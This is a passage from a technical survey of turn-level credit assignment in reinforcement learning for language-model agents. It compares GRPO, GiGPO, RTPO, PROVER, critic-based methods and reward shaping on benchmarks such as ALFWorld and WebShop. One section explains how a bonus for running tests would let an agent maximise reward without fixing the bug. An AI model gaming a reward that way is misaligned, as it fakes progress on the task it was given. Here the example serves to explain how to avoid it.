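Combining the signals helps a lot, but the further gain from adapting the mixture is less certain, because each figure comes from the best of about 60 checkpoints in a single training run, tested on 128 tasks. The mixing weight also depends on the output the policy sampled. This makes the combined baseline depend on the action, so the proof that baselines leave the gradient unbiased does not apply.

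### Why the published gains are hard to compare

These papers use the same benchmarks and models, but their results for the same method differ widely. The table gives success rates with the 1.5B model.

| Study and new method | ALFWorld: GRPO | GiGPO | New method | WebShop: GRPO | GiGPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, GiGPO | 72.8% | 86.7% | – | 56.8% | 65.0% | – |
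| Fang and colleagues, ProxMO | 70.3% | 85.2% | 90.6% | 52.2% | 62.3% | 67.1% |
| Cheng and colleagues, GraphGPO | 77.9% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 71.4% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| Li and colleagues, SALT | 81.8% | – | 85.2% | 72.2% | – | 74.7% |

GRPO's score varies between rows by 11 points on ALFWorld and 20 on WebShop, which is more than most of the new methods add. Only comparisons within a row are therefore informative. GiGPO's lead over GRPO on ALFWorld is 13 to 15 points in all three studies that measured it, which is good evidence that GiGPO is better there. On WebShop its lead is 8 to 10 points in two studies but only 2.5 in the third, where GRPO scored much higher than in the other two.

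The comparison with PPO, which trains a critic, needs the same caution. With the same 1.5B model, PPO reached 54.4% on ALFWorld in the GiGPO paper and 83.5% in the SALT paper, so the lower score probably reflects the training setup.

### Restoring every turn: RTPO

The training code can restore a state and try several actions from it, rather than relying on separate runs to reach the same state by chance. Restoring guarantees that the starting states match, including their hidden parts, so it provides the kind of evidence Zhang's survey ranks highest.

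Reverse-Turn Policy Optimization (RTPO), which Li and colleagues published in August 2026, does this at every turn. The policy first completes one ordinary run, called the trunk, and the system saves a snapshot at each turn. Training then starts at the last turn and works backward:

1. Restore the snapshot and sample $G-1$ new outputs.
2. Continue each one to the end of the episode with the current policy.
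3. Subtract the mean return of these continuations to get the advantages.
4. Update the policy on the new outputs at this turn only, then move to the turn before.

The trunk supplies the starting points but is not included in the loss. By the time training reaches an early turn, the policy has already improved at the later ones, so a good early action is less likely to fail because of a later mistake. Sampling new continuations also makes it unnecessary to correct outdated ones with importance ratios.

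The proof that this procedure converges to an optimal policy assumes that the policy for later turns stays fixed while the policy for earlier turns is trained. A language model uses the same weights at every turn, so training it on turn 3 also changes its behavior at turn 4. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply to the models in the experiments.

RTPO generates far more text than GRPO. If each continuation takes as many turns as the trunk had left, an episode of $T$ turns requires $T+(G-1)\,T(T+1)/2$ turns of generation, compared with $GT$ for GRPO. With $G=8$, the difference grows quickly:

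| Turns per episode | GRPO | RTPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 110 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 96 | 558 | 5.8 |
| 60 | 480 | 12,870 | 26.8 |

The turns must also train one after another, so a 60-turn episode requires 60 rounds of generation and updating.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a calculation tool and on questions that require web search. RTPO averaged 61.7% over eight benchmarks, compared with 53.7% for GRPO and 57.7% for SeeUPO, another method that updates turn by turn. RTPO therefore leads by 8.0 and 4.0 percentage points. The abstract reports improvements of 21.5% and 10.8%, which are RTPO's percentage gain over the untrained model minus the corresponding gain for each of the other methods.

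Much of this lead may not come from better credit assignment, because RTPO also trains on the exact prompts that the model received and the other methods in this comparison did not. When every method had the full history, RTPO averaged 79.1% on four mathematics benchmarks, one point more than ARPO, a method that branches during rollouts. Two of these benchmarks have only 30 problems each.

Another test compared new continuations with reused old ones. With new continuations, correct answers rose from 44 to 64 on three search benchmarks with 403 questions in total, but fell from 261 to 254 on a fourth with 2,096 questions. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the longer searches in the first three.

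### Restoring two chosen states: PROVER

PROVER, from September 2026, reduces the cost by testing only one part of a run. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a language model as a judge to choose where to look. The judge reads a successful run, searches the failed runs for recurring difficulties and selects a short segment of the successful run that may have avoided them. The system then restores the states just before and just after the segment and runs $K$ new continuations from each. The estimated value of the segment is the difference between the two success rates:

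$$\hat\Delta=\hat V_{\text{after}}-\hat V_{\text{before}}.$$

If $\hat\Delta$ is positive, the code adds $\lambda\hat\Delta$ to the GRPO advantage of every token the model generated in the segment. The judge selects which segment to test but doesn't determine its score.

If the judge chose Run A's edit at turn 4, the true success rates would be 58% before it and 90% after it. The difference of 0.32 is exactly the edit's per-turn advantage because the edit's result is predictable. If the environment responds at random, the difference also includes luck, which is why Jung and colleagues assume a deterministic segment.

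With eight continuations from each state, the estimate for this edit would have a standard error of 0.20. Setting negative estimates to zero also biases the bonus upward. A segment that leaves the chance of success unchanged at 50% would still get a positive estimate about 40% of the time, and its average $\hat\Delta$ would be 0.10 instead of zero. The judge selects only from successful runs, so Run C's wrong edit would get no extra penalty.

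Jung and colleagues tested PROVER on ALFWorld, WebShop and a question-answering task with search. Its average performance was higher than GRPO's by a relative 9.9% with a 2-billion-parameter model and 7.1% with a 4-billion-parameter one. It also had a higher average than GiGPO and than a GRPO run with enough additional rollouts to match the continuations. This last comparison shows that the gain doesn't come merely from generating more episodes, although it leaves out the judge's computation.

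### What the environment must support

| Method | Extra rollouts | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, HGPO, ProxMO, SALT, GraphGPO, GACA | None | States that repeat, exactly or approximately |
| RTPO | $G-1$ continuations from every turn of the trunk | A snapshot at every turn |
| PROVER | $2K$ continuations for each tested segment, plus the judge | Restoring the states before and after the segment |

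For a coding agent, a restored state has to include the whole environment. A copy of the container's disk captures the files but not a server that was running in memory. Each continuation also needs its own copy of the environment.

Without snapshots, the system can start a new copy of the environment and repeat the recorded commands. This takes no new model output, but each command has to run again, and the copy reaches the same state only if the environment is deterministic. Replay suits a text game such as ALFWorld better than a project with slow or unreliable tests.

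Live websites usually allow neither method, because an agent can't unsend a message or restore yesterday's stock levels. The calculation and search tasks in the RTPO experiments avoid most of these problems because nearly all of their state is in the text. For a coding agent with 60 turns, generation already takes about 27 times as much computation as it does with GRPO, and saving and restoring containers would add to that.

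## Learned critics and turn-level advantages

Restoring a state and running the agent to the end many times gives a good estimate of that state's value, but each estimate requires extra episodes. A critic learns to predict the value from the history alone. Once trained, it can estimate the value at every turn of an ordinary episode without repeated states or extra rollouts.

### Turning predictions into credit

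Let $\hat V(h)$ be the critic's prediction of the return still to come. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, compares the prediction before a turn with the reward and the prediction after it:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V(h_{t+1})-\hat V(h_t).$$

If the only reward is a final 1 or 0 and $\gamma=1$, the TD error is the change in the predicted chance of success. At the last turn, the actual result replaces the next prediction. Shen and colleagues show that with an exact critic, an action's average TD error equals its per-turn advantage. A single TD error also includes randomness from the environment's response.

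Suppose a critic predicts success with probability 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 at the start of three turns, and the episode then fails. The TD errors are +0.3, −0.4 and −0.2. They sum to −0.3, which is the return of 0 minus the first prediction. GRPO would give all three turns the same negative advantage, whereas using the TD errors as advantages would reinforce the first turn and discourage the other two.

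An action's effects may take several turns to appear. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues analyzed in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), therefore adds later TD errors with decreasing weights:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\hat A_{t+1}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Training code starts at the last turn and works backward. With $\gamma=1$, the example gives:

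| Turn | Prediction before | Prediction or result after | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.05 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

At $\lambda=0$, each turn's credit is its own TD error. At $\lambda=1$, the later predictions cancel, so each turn's credit is the return minus the prediction at the start of that turn. The first turn's credit becomes negative once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.58.

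### Noise against critic error

If the prediction of 0.6 is correct, the first turn raised the chance of success by 0.3. With $\lambda=1$, the turn's advantage estimate still averages +0.3, because it is +0.7 in the 60% of continuations that succeed and −0.3 in the 40% that fail. But these estimates are much noisier than a constant +0.3.

If the true chance after the first turn is still 0.3, the turn deserves no credit. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives it +0.3 anyway, and collecting more episodes doesn't correct the mistake. For a single final reward and $\gamma=1$, expanding the sum shows how such errors enter:

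$$\hat A_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{j=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{j-1}\hat V(h_{t+j})+\lambda^{T-t}R-\hat V(h_t).$$

The critic's next prediction has a weight of $1-\lambda$, so with $\lambda=0.9$, 10% of its error enters the advantage estimate. An error in $\hat V(h_t)$ affects only the baseline and does not change the expected gradient. In a 60-turn episode with $\lambda=0.95$, the actual result has a weight of only 5% in the first turn's estimate, so the credit for early turns depends almost entirely on the critic.

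Schulman and colleagues point out that a discount $\gamma$ below 1 biases the estimate of the undiscounted gradient even with a perfect critic, while $\lambda$ below 1 does so only when the critic is wrong. In their experiments, the best $\lambda$ was much lower than the best $\gamma$.

The critic also affects how training treats a turn limit. Shen and colleagues set the final value to zero when an episode truly ends and use the critic's prediction when the system cuts a rollout short. If the limit is part of the task, running out of turns is a failure and zero is correct. If an agent gets more turns in evaluation than in training, using the critic's prediction avoids penalizing a run that was on course to succeed.

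### One value per token or one per turn

A token-level critic makes a prediction before every token the model generates, while a turn-level critic makes one per turn, after receiving the latest observation.

Ren and colleagues examined a token-level critic's predictions during the training of a search agent. Across 2,048 episodes, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the within-episode variance in those predictions. This is plausible, since a search result can change the agent's chance of success far more than one more token does. But the figure describes only the critic's predictions, and the critic may miss real differences between tokens.

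The choice also changes the meaning of $\lambda$. If $\lambda=0.95$ applies per token, the TD error at the end of a 200-token output reaches the first token with a weight of about 0.00004. If it applies per turn, each turn's advantage includes 95% of the next turn's. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Turn-PPO* that token-level PPO must therefore keep both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ at 1. The advantage is then the return minus the critic's current prediction, so the critic removes noise from earlier turns but not from later ones.

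### ArCHer: turns above, tokens below

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, used one learning algorithm for turns and another for tokens. At the turn level, a critic learns both $Q$ and $V$ by minimizing

$$\big(Q(h_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma\bar V(h_{t+1})\big)^2,$$

where $\bar V$ is a slowly updated copy of $V$. To train $V$, the method samples new outputs from the current policy and averages their $Q$ values. At the token level, REINFORCE uses $Q-V$ as the reward for each complete output.

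This critic can learn from episodes that older policies generated, because its target covers only one recorded turn and $V$ accounts for what the current policy would do next. Reusing old episodes reduces how much the agent must interact with the environment. In Twenty Questions, where the agent identifies a hidden word by asking yes-or-no questions, a small GPT-2 model trained with ArCHer reached an average return of −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples. PPO needed more than 100,000, but it also discards old data, so the difference doesn't show how much the turn-level critic contributed. On a simpler detective game, ArCHer only matched the best earlier method.

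Zhou and colleagues also prove error bounds for the two kinds of critic. The bound for a token-level critic is larger by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the maximum length of an output. With a maximum of 64 tokens and $\gamma=0.95$, the factor is 7.6. These are worst-case bounds, so the errors of actual critics may differ by much less.

### Turn-PPO

Turn-PPO applies ordinary PPO to complete turns. It computes GAE from one prediction per turn and gives the resulting advantage to the whole output. The critic minimizes

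$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac12\big(\hat V(h_{i,t})-G^{\gamma}_{i,t}\big)^2,$$

where $G^{\gamma}_{i,t}$ is the discounted reward from turn $t$ onward. The method also clips the probability ratio of the whole output instead of each token's ratio, so a comparison with token-level PPO tests two changes at once.

Li and colleagues trained agents on WebShop and Sokoban. The table gives average rewards.

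| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-PPO's lead is large on Sokoban, but on WebShop it is small enough to be random variation. Turning off Qwen3's long reasoning affected WebShop results far more than the choice between the two kinds of PPO. In ablations with Qwen3's reasoning on, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.9$ worked best for Turn-PPO.

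To find out why GRPO collapsed, Li and colleagues changed one part of it at a time on WebShop, using Qwen3 with reasoning. Dropping the division by the standard deviation didn't help, and removing the KL penalty made little difference. Using more tasks with fewer runs each only delayed the collapse. They conclude that GRPO collapses because it gives every turn in a run the same advantage and because advantages estimated from samples have high variance. In their account, this leads to over-training on the easier turns.

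The experiments rule out some explanations but don't test this one directly. GRPO also gave every turn the same advantage when Qwen3's reasoning was off, and it reached 0.78 without collapsing, so uniform credit alone can't be enough to cause collapse. On WebShop, PPO also had the benefit of 256 different tasks per iteration, while GRPO used 16 tasks with 16 runs each. In RAGEN, GRPO was more stable than PPO on Frozen Lake.

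### Adding token credit back

Two papers from October 2026 combine turn-level and token-level credit. Ren and colleagues' method, MPO, uses

$$\hat A_{t,j}=\hat A_t^{\text{turn}}+\beta\,(a_{t,j}-\bar a_t),$$

where $a_{t,j}$ is a GAE estimate from the token-level TD errors within turn $t$, and $\bar a_t$ is its average over the turn. Subtracting the average means that the second term moves credit between tokens without changing the turn's mean. The table gives single-attempt success rates for a 4-billion-parameter search agent on three sets of difficult questions.

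| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.3% | 33.9% | 8.5% |
| Token-level PPO | 40.9% | 31.7% | 7.2% |
| Turn credit only ($\beta=0$) | 41.8% | 34.2% | 7.9% |
| Turn and token credit ($\beta=1$) | 48.1% | 39.5% | 9.9% |

Turn credit alone improved on token-level PPO by only 0.7 to 2.5 points, and adding token credit gained another 2.0 to 6.3. A likely reason is that the model often makes its decision partway through its reasoning, and turn credit doesn't distinguish that point from the rest of the output. The last two rows also use turn-level importance ratios. With token ratios, the combined method scored 45.7%, 36.4% and 8.9%, so the turn-level ratios explain part of its lead over PPO.

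Each setting had only one training run. On BrowseComp-Plus, reducing the turn-level $\lambda$ from 0.80 to 0.60 lowered the score by 0.6 points, while increasing it from 0.80 to 0.85 lowered the score by 1.7 points. The smaller change in $\lambda$ came with the larger drop, which suggests that differences of a point or two may be noise.

*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula, but its critic has separate outputs for turn values and token values. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, combining turn-level and token-level credit gave a higher average success rate on ALFWorld and WebShop than using either alone. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA reached 95.5% on ALFWorld and 76.0% on WebShop. The reported variation comes from sampling the same trained model three times, so it doesn't include differences between training runs.

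Their token-level GAE uses $\gamma=\lambda=1$, so all tokens in an output share the same future rewards. Subtracting the output's average cancels those rewards and leaves only differences between the critic's predictions. If predicted success rises from 0.3 to 0.6 halfway through an output, the tokens before the rise get an adjustment of +0.15 and those after it get −0.15, whether the episode succeeds or fails.

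Chen and colleagues also report that the PPO baseline in the GiGPO paper copies the episode's reward to the end of every output and computes GAE within each output separately, so no credit passes between turns through the critic. PPO's low ALFWorld score in that paper is therefore poor evidence against critics that connect turns.

### Odysseus: games of more than 100 turns

In *Odysseus*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to play *Super Mario Land*, where a run often takes more than 100 turns. At each turn, the model receives the current frame, describes it, reasons about it and chooses which buttons to press. The reward is the distance Mario moved forward during the turn.

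The critic is a small convolutional network that predicts one value per turn from the frame. The advantage is the discounted reward from that turn onward minus this prediction, which corresponds to $\lambda=1$.

Shi and colleagues compared several methods on one difficult passage, with up to 80 turns per episode and 380,000 training samples. PPO with this critic learned much more than the methods without a critic, of which only GRPO with whole-episode returns improved visibly. Reinforce++ is the most informative comparison because it used the same discounted returns as PPO but subtracted the batch average instead of a critic's prediction. All the methods shared one learning rate, 50 times the rate in the main training run, so tuning each method separately might narrow the gap.

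The experiment also doesn't test whether a critic can assign credit for a final result to actions 100 turns earlier. The game gives a reward at every turn, and with $\gamma=0.95$ a reward 100 turns later has a weight of only 0.6%. Most of an action's credit comes from the next few dozen turns.

Setting all negative advantages to zero made PPO more stable, but it can also lead the policy to favor risky actions that are worse than average. Suppose an action's advantage is +4 half the time and −6 the other half. Its mean advantage is −1, but setting the negative values to zero raises the mean to +2.

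For the main run, Shi and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 frames from gameplay videos, which a stronger model had labelled with descriptions and actions. They then used reinforcement learning on five levels, with up to 400 turns per episode. Average progress rose from 270 to 1,512 units out of a possible 2,316, and reached 1,355 without the fine-tuning. They did not compare the main run with one that had no critic, so the evidence for the critic comes from the shorter passage.

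### Memory and slow learning

Shi and colleagues say that a critic based on a large model nearly doubles memory and computation. Predicting once per turn doesn't solve this by itself. Li and colleagues note that turn-level and token-level PPO take the same amount of computation, because the critic still has to process the whole text.

A smaller critic needs less compute. The convolutional network works for Mario because the frame shows most of what matters, but a coding agent's history has no similarly compact summary. Chen and colleagues instead built their critic from the first two of the language model's 28 layers. Compared with a critic that kept all 28, median critic time fell by about 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop, and average success was higher. These are short text tasks, and a long debugging session may require a deeper critic.

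Sparse rewards are harder to work around. If the only reward comes at the end of an episode, the critic's undiscounted target is the same at every turn. A batch of 128 episodes with 60 turns each therefore contains 7,680 predictions to train but only 128 final rewards to learn from.

Training each prediction on the next one has a different drawback, because information from the final reward reaches earlier predictions only gradually. In the ArCHer experiments, a token-level method of this kind took more than ten days to converge on one task, while imitating the better runs took less than a day. Ren et al. and Li et al. avoid this delay by training their critics directly on returns, which are noisier targets.

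Critics also need careful tuning. Li and colleagues found that the critic's learning rate had to be 5 to 10 times the policy's, and that even slight changes to either rate could make training fail.

### Good predictions, poor rankings

A critic can predict returns well on average and still be useless for credit assignment. Suppose half the tasks have a 90% success rate and half have 10%, and the critic has learned only to tell the two kinds apart. Its explained variance, the share of the variance in returns that its predictions account for, is 64%. But its prediction stays the same throughout an episode, so with $\lambda=1$ every turn gets the same advantage, as in GRPO, and with $\lambda=0$ only the last turn gets any credit.

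Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested for this problem on ALFWorld and WebShop. They took histories from episodes, sampled several actions at each one, and ran the episode to its end several times after each action. They checked how often PPO's critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the measured returns. Agreement fell as the number of remaining turns grew, and approached chance for the decisions furthest from the end. Explained variance also fell with distance from the end, and the ranking accuracy fluctuated during training.

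Part of this drop may come from noise in the test. Suppose two actions lead to success 50% and 55% of the time, and the test runs each action eight times. Even a perfect critic would agree with the measured order only about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. Early actions may often differ this little, because the agent still has time to recover. The result shows that the critic's rankings far from the end had little relation to the measured ones, but some of the differences between actions may be too small to matter.

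### Predicting success separately

The method that Liu and colleagues propose, SCALE, adds a second output to the critic that predicts the probability of success, $P(h)$. It applies GAE to the changes in this probability and adds the result to the usual advantage:

$$\hat A_t=\hat A_t^{V}+\beta\,c\,\hat A_t^{S}.$$

The weight $c$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how reliable the success predictions are in the current batch. It is the product of two scores. The first compares the predictions' mean squared error with that of always predicting the batch's success rate, and the second is the predictions' explained variance. If the average prediction matches the success rate, the two scores are almost equal, so $c is roughly the square of either one. In that case, with a success rate of 50% and a mean squared error of 0.15, both scores are 0.4 and $c$ is 0.16.

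With Qwen2.5-7B, SCALE reached 97.4% on ALFWorld and 83.8% on WebShop, compared with 94.5% and 79.7% for the best competing methods. The paper's success rates for PPO and GRPO on these tasks are identical to those in the GiGPO paper, so they probably come from there rather than from new runs.

The ablations with Qwen3-8B are more informative. They use the tool-use benchmarks BFCL-v4 and AppWorld, and scores are averages over four attempts per task.

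| Version | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.3% | 26.7% |
| SCALE without the success output | 43.3% | 39.9% |
| Success output trained but not used for credit | 46.3% | 44.0% |
| Success credit from one turn's change only | 39.8% | 31.1% |
| Success credit without the reliability weight | 48.0% | 45.8% |
| Full SCALE | 51.8% | 49.1% |

Without success prediction, the method still achieved almost half of its gain over PPO on BFCL-v4 and more than half on AppWorld. Some of this gain may come from giving each turn a single advantage, as Turn-PPO does. Training the critic to predict success improved results further, even when the policy didn't use those predictions.

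Using only the change over one turn, equivalent to $\lambda=0$, was worse than using no success credit. This is consistent with errors in the critic's next prediction passing directly into the update.

On tasks with a single reward of 0 or 1 and no discount, the expected return equals the probability of success, so the second output can't add information about the task. It may still help because it uses a different loss and its own $\lambda$. Liu and colleagues also report higher explained variance and lower critic loss than PPO on all five of their benchmarks. However, both metrics measure average prediction accuracy, and a critic can do well on both while ranking actions badly.

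## Turn-level rewards, judges and hindsight

A critic learns about individual turns only from the rewards the environment already gives. Developers can add information, such as a check on whether a search found the right page, a list of subgoals, or a reassessment of each turn once its consequences are known. Some of these signals only reduce noise, but others change the objective, and the agent may then learn to earn the added reward without finishing the task.

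### When added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Suppose a developer gives the coding agent a bonus of 0.3 every time it runs the tests. Run A took four turns besides its test run, so with a limit of 12 turns, an agent could fix the bug, run the tests eight times and earn 3.4. An agent that runs the tests 12 times and fixes nothing earns 3.6, so the policy that earns the most reward no longer fixes the bug.

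Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Their method, potential-based shaping, starts from a potential $\Phi(h)$, which is any function that gives each history a number. It rewards a turn for the change in potential:

$$F_t=\gamma\Phi(h_{t+1})-\Phi(h_t),\qquad \Phi(h_{T+1})=0.$$

The potential after the last turn is zero however the episode ends. When we add up the discounted rewards, each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

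$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}F_t=\gamma^{T}\Phi(h_{T+1})-\Phi(h_1)=-\Phi(h_1).$$

Since $h_1$ is just the task, the added rewards shift every policy's return on that task by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. For example, let the potential be 0.3 once the agent has seen the failing test and 0 before. Without a discount, the first test run adds 0.3 to the reward, later runs add nothing, and the end of the episode subtracts 0.3.

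Such rewards can still reduce noise. Without a discount, the added rewards from turn $t$ onward sum to $-\Phi(h_t)$, which acts as a baseline because it is fixed before the model writes its output. This has no effect in plain GRPO, because every run in a group starts from the same $h_1$ and subtracting the group mean removes the shared shift.

The guarantee fails if the final potential varies, because an agent then gains by ending in a promising situation even if it fails the task. It can also fail if each turn gets credit only for its own change in potential and none for later rewards. With that kind of credit, the expected gradient is correct if the potential equals the true state value $V$, because the credit is then the TD error of a perfect critic. With other potentials, the gradient is generally incorrect.

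### Separate rewards for searching and answering

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that may search Wikipedia once before answering a question. The first turn earns 0.2 if the search runs without an error and 0.5 if an accepted answer appears in the results. The outcome reward is 1 for an exactly matching answer, plus 0.5 if the answer contains an accepted one and up to 0.4 for correct formatting.

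Their method, MT-GRPO, normalizes the turn rewards and the outcome rewards separately within the group, which gives $\hat A^T$ and $\hat A^O$. The advantages for the two turns are

$$\hat A_1=\hat A^T+\lambda\hat A^O,\qquad \hat A_2=\hat A^O.$$

If the agent finds the right page but answers wrongly, the first turn can still get a positive advantage while the second gets a negative one. The table compares three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B on these rewards.

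| Training signal | Searches that ran | Results containing the answer | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All rewards added up, one advantage per run | 100% | 74.5% | 33.5% |
| MT-GRPO | 100% | 78.5% | 50.1% |

The model in the first row had stopped searching and lost most of its format score, so beating it is weak evidence. Comparing the other two rows is a better test because both versions received the same rewards. Their search results were almost equally good, but MT-GRPO scored 17 points higher on exact answers, so most of its advantage came from the second turn.

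At that turn, the summed version still counts the search rewards the agent has already earned. Removing them is the reward-to-go step from the policy gradient derivation, which reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. Normalizing the two kinds of reward separately also changes their relative weight, so the reduction in noise may not explain the whole gain. Rewarding good searches changes the objective, but the agent can't collect the bonus repeatedly because it gets only one search.

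### GTPO: discounted returns for each turn

*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) trains models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code in up to three turns. Its method, GTPO, gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and subtracts 0.1 for each turn with a format error. Each turn's return is the discounted reward from that turn onward, as in GiGPO, but the training code normalizes these returns over all turns of all sampled runs. A wrong answer earns partial credit of up to 0.5, depending on how closely its code resembles the code of correct runs in the same group.

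Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.3% on five mathematics benchmarks with GTPO and 49.8% with GRPO. In an ablation on two of the benchmarks, the new turn rewards raised the average from 43.9% to 46.2%, the discount lowered it to 45.3%, and the similarity reward raised it to 46.9%.

The largest of these steps changes the objective as well as credit assignment. The GRPO version gives a correct answer zero reward if any turn has a format error, while GTPO subtracts only 0.1. The similarity reward also changes the objective, because a wrong program can earn credit for resembling a correct one.

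### Milestones within an episode

In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) first examined where GRPO fails. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on ALFWorld and grouped the tasks by the length of the best solution. The success rate was 76.7% on tasks that need at most four actions and 53.5% on tasks that need more than seven. Throughout training, 39% to 47% of the sampled runs reached at least one milestone, such as picking up the right object, but failed the task and received zero reward.

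They also report that fewer than 27% of the runs succeeded fully and that the rest gave no learning signal. But a failed run does give a signal when another run in its group succeeds, because its advantage is then negative. The figure of under 27% is also hard to reconcile with their training curve, on which GRPO reaches 60% success by iteration 120. GRPO does, however, treat a run that nearly finished like one that achieved nothing.

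Their method, BEACON, divides each run into segments that end at milestones. A detector finds the milestones from changes that the environment reports, such as a successful heating step in ALFWorld or a useful page change in WebShop. If segment $k$ ends with a milestone at turn $t_k$, a turn in that segment earns

$$r_t=R_{\text{ms}}\,\gamma^{\,t_k-t},\qquad \gamma=0.95.$$

The code compares this reward with the average reward per turn among the runs that reached the same milestone, and adds the difference to the GRPO advantage. Suppose $R_{\text{ms}}=1$ and two runs reach a milestone, one in three turns and the other in six. The average is 0.917.

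| Turns left until the milestone | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment advantage | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.08 |

The faster run contains only the last three columns, so the segment term reinforces the turns just before a milestone and discourages slow approaches. The term depends on a turn's position, not on whether the turn was useful, and it does not penalize a run that never reaches the milestone.

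| Method, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, long tasks | ALFWorld, all tasks | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.5% | 72.8% | 56.8% | 21.1% |
| GiGPO | 79.5% | 86.1% | 65.0% | 25.8% |
| BEACON | 92.9% | 91.4% | 75.6% | 45.3% |

ScienceWorld is a set of text-based simulated science experiments. The overall GRPO and GiGPO scores on ALFWorld and WebShop match those in the GiGPO paper, so they may not come from new runs.

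The choice of milestones mattered in the ablations. Success on ALFWorld was 74.2%, barely above GRPO, when five random positions replaced the milestones, and 82.8% when half the real milestones were missing. Setting $\gamma$ to 1, so that every turn in a segment earns the same reward, lowered success to 71.8%.

BEACON's milestone rewards don't telescope to a constant, so they change the objective. When the researchers trained on the segment term alone, success on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%. They explain that this term can reinforce actions that reach milestones but lead to failure. On WebShop, the same version reached 67.9%, because reaching milestones there usually means the agent is on course to buy the right product.

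### TRACE: how predictable is the answer?

Some tasks have no natural milestones. For questions with short known answers, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure progress with a frozen copy of the starting model. After each tool call, the copy computes the average log-probability per token, $\bar\ell_k$, of the correct answer given the history so far. The value of the history and the credit for the next turn are

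$$d_k=-\bar\ell_k+0.1,\qquad V_k=\log\frac{d_0}{d_k},\qquad \delta_k=V_{k+1}-V_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

The quantity $d_k$ measures how far the model still is from predicting the answer. If it starts at 4 and is 4, 2 and 1 after the next three turns, the credits for those turns are 0, 0.69 and 0.69. Halving the distance earns the same credit at any point, and a redundant search earns none.

These credits telescope, so padding an episode with useless searches doesn't raise their sum. But the sum is the value of the final history, which can be high even if the agent then answers wrongly. TRACE also gives each turn credit only for progress in the near future. It therefore departs from potential-based shaping in both ways described above and changes the expected update. The history includes the agent's own text, so listing many candidate answers might also make the correct one easier to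 predict.

The full method averages $\delta$ over three turns, with weights in the ratio 1 : 0.8 : 0.64, so a search that returns a useful link can share the credit when the agent opens the page. As Tao and colleagues acknowledge, the credits then no longer telescope exactly. In a long episode, progress in the first turn adds 0.41 times its size to the total credit, while progress in the last turn adds 1.71 times its size. The method also adds some outcome credit to the last three turns, then multiplies the whole turn signal by 0.2 and adds it to the GRPO advantage.

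The agents trained on synthetic questions that required several documents, with up to 60 tool calls per question. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions over a fixed document collection, and average accuracy across BrowseComp-Plus and three open-web benchmarks.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 4B | Average, 4B | BrowseComp-Plus, 30B | Average, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
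| GRPO | 30.0% | 29.5% | 36.4% | 32.5% |
| GiGPO | 27.7% | 26.5% | 33.0% | 29.7% |
| TRACE | 35.6% | 34.0% | 42.6% | 38.1% |

TRACE outperformed GRPO on all four benchmarks with both models. In the ablations on BrowseComp-Plus with the 4B model, using the log-ratio as credit gave 35.5% accuracy, and using the raw change in log-probability gave 32.4%. Spreading credit over the longest window tested lowered accuracy to 28.9%, below GRPO. Each ablation is a single training run.

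### TRIAL: scoring a turn after seeing its result

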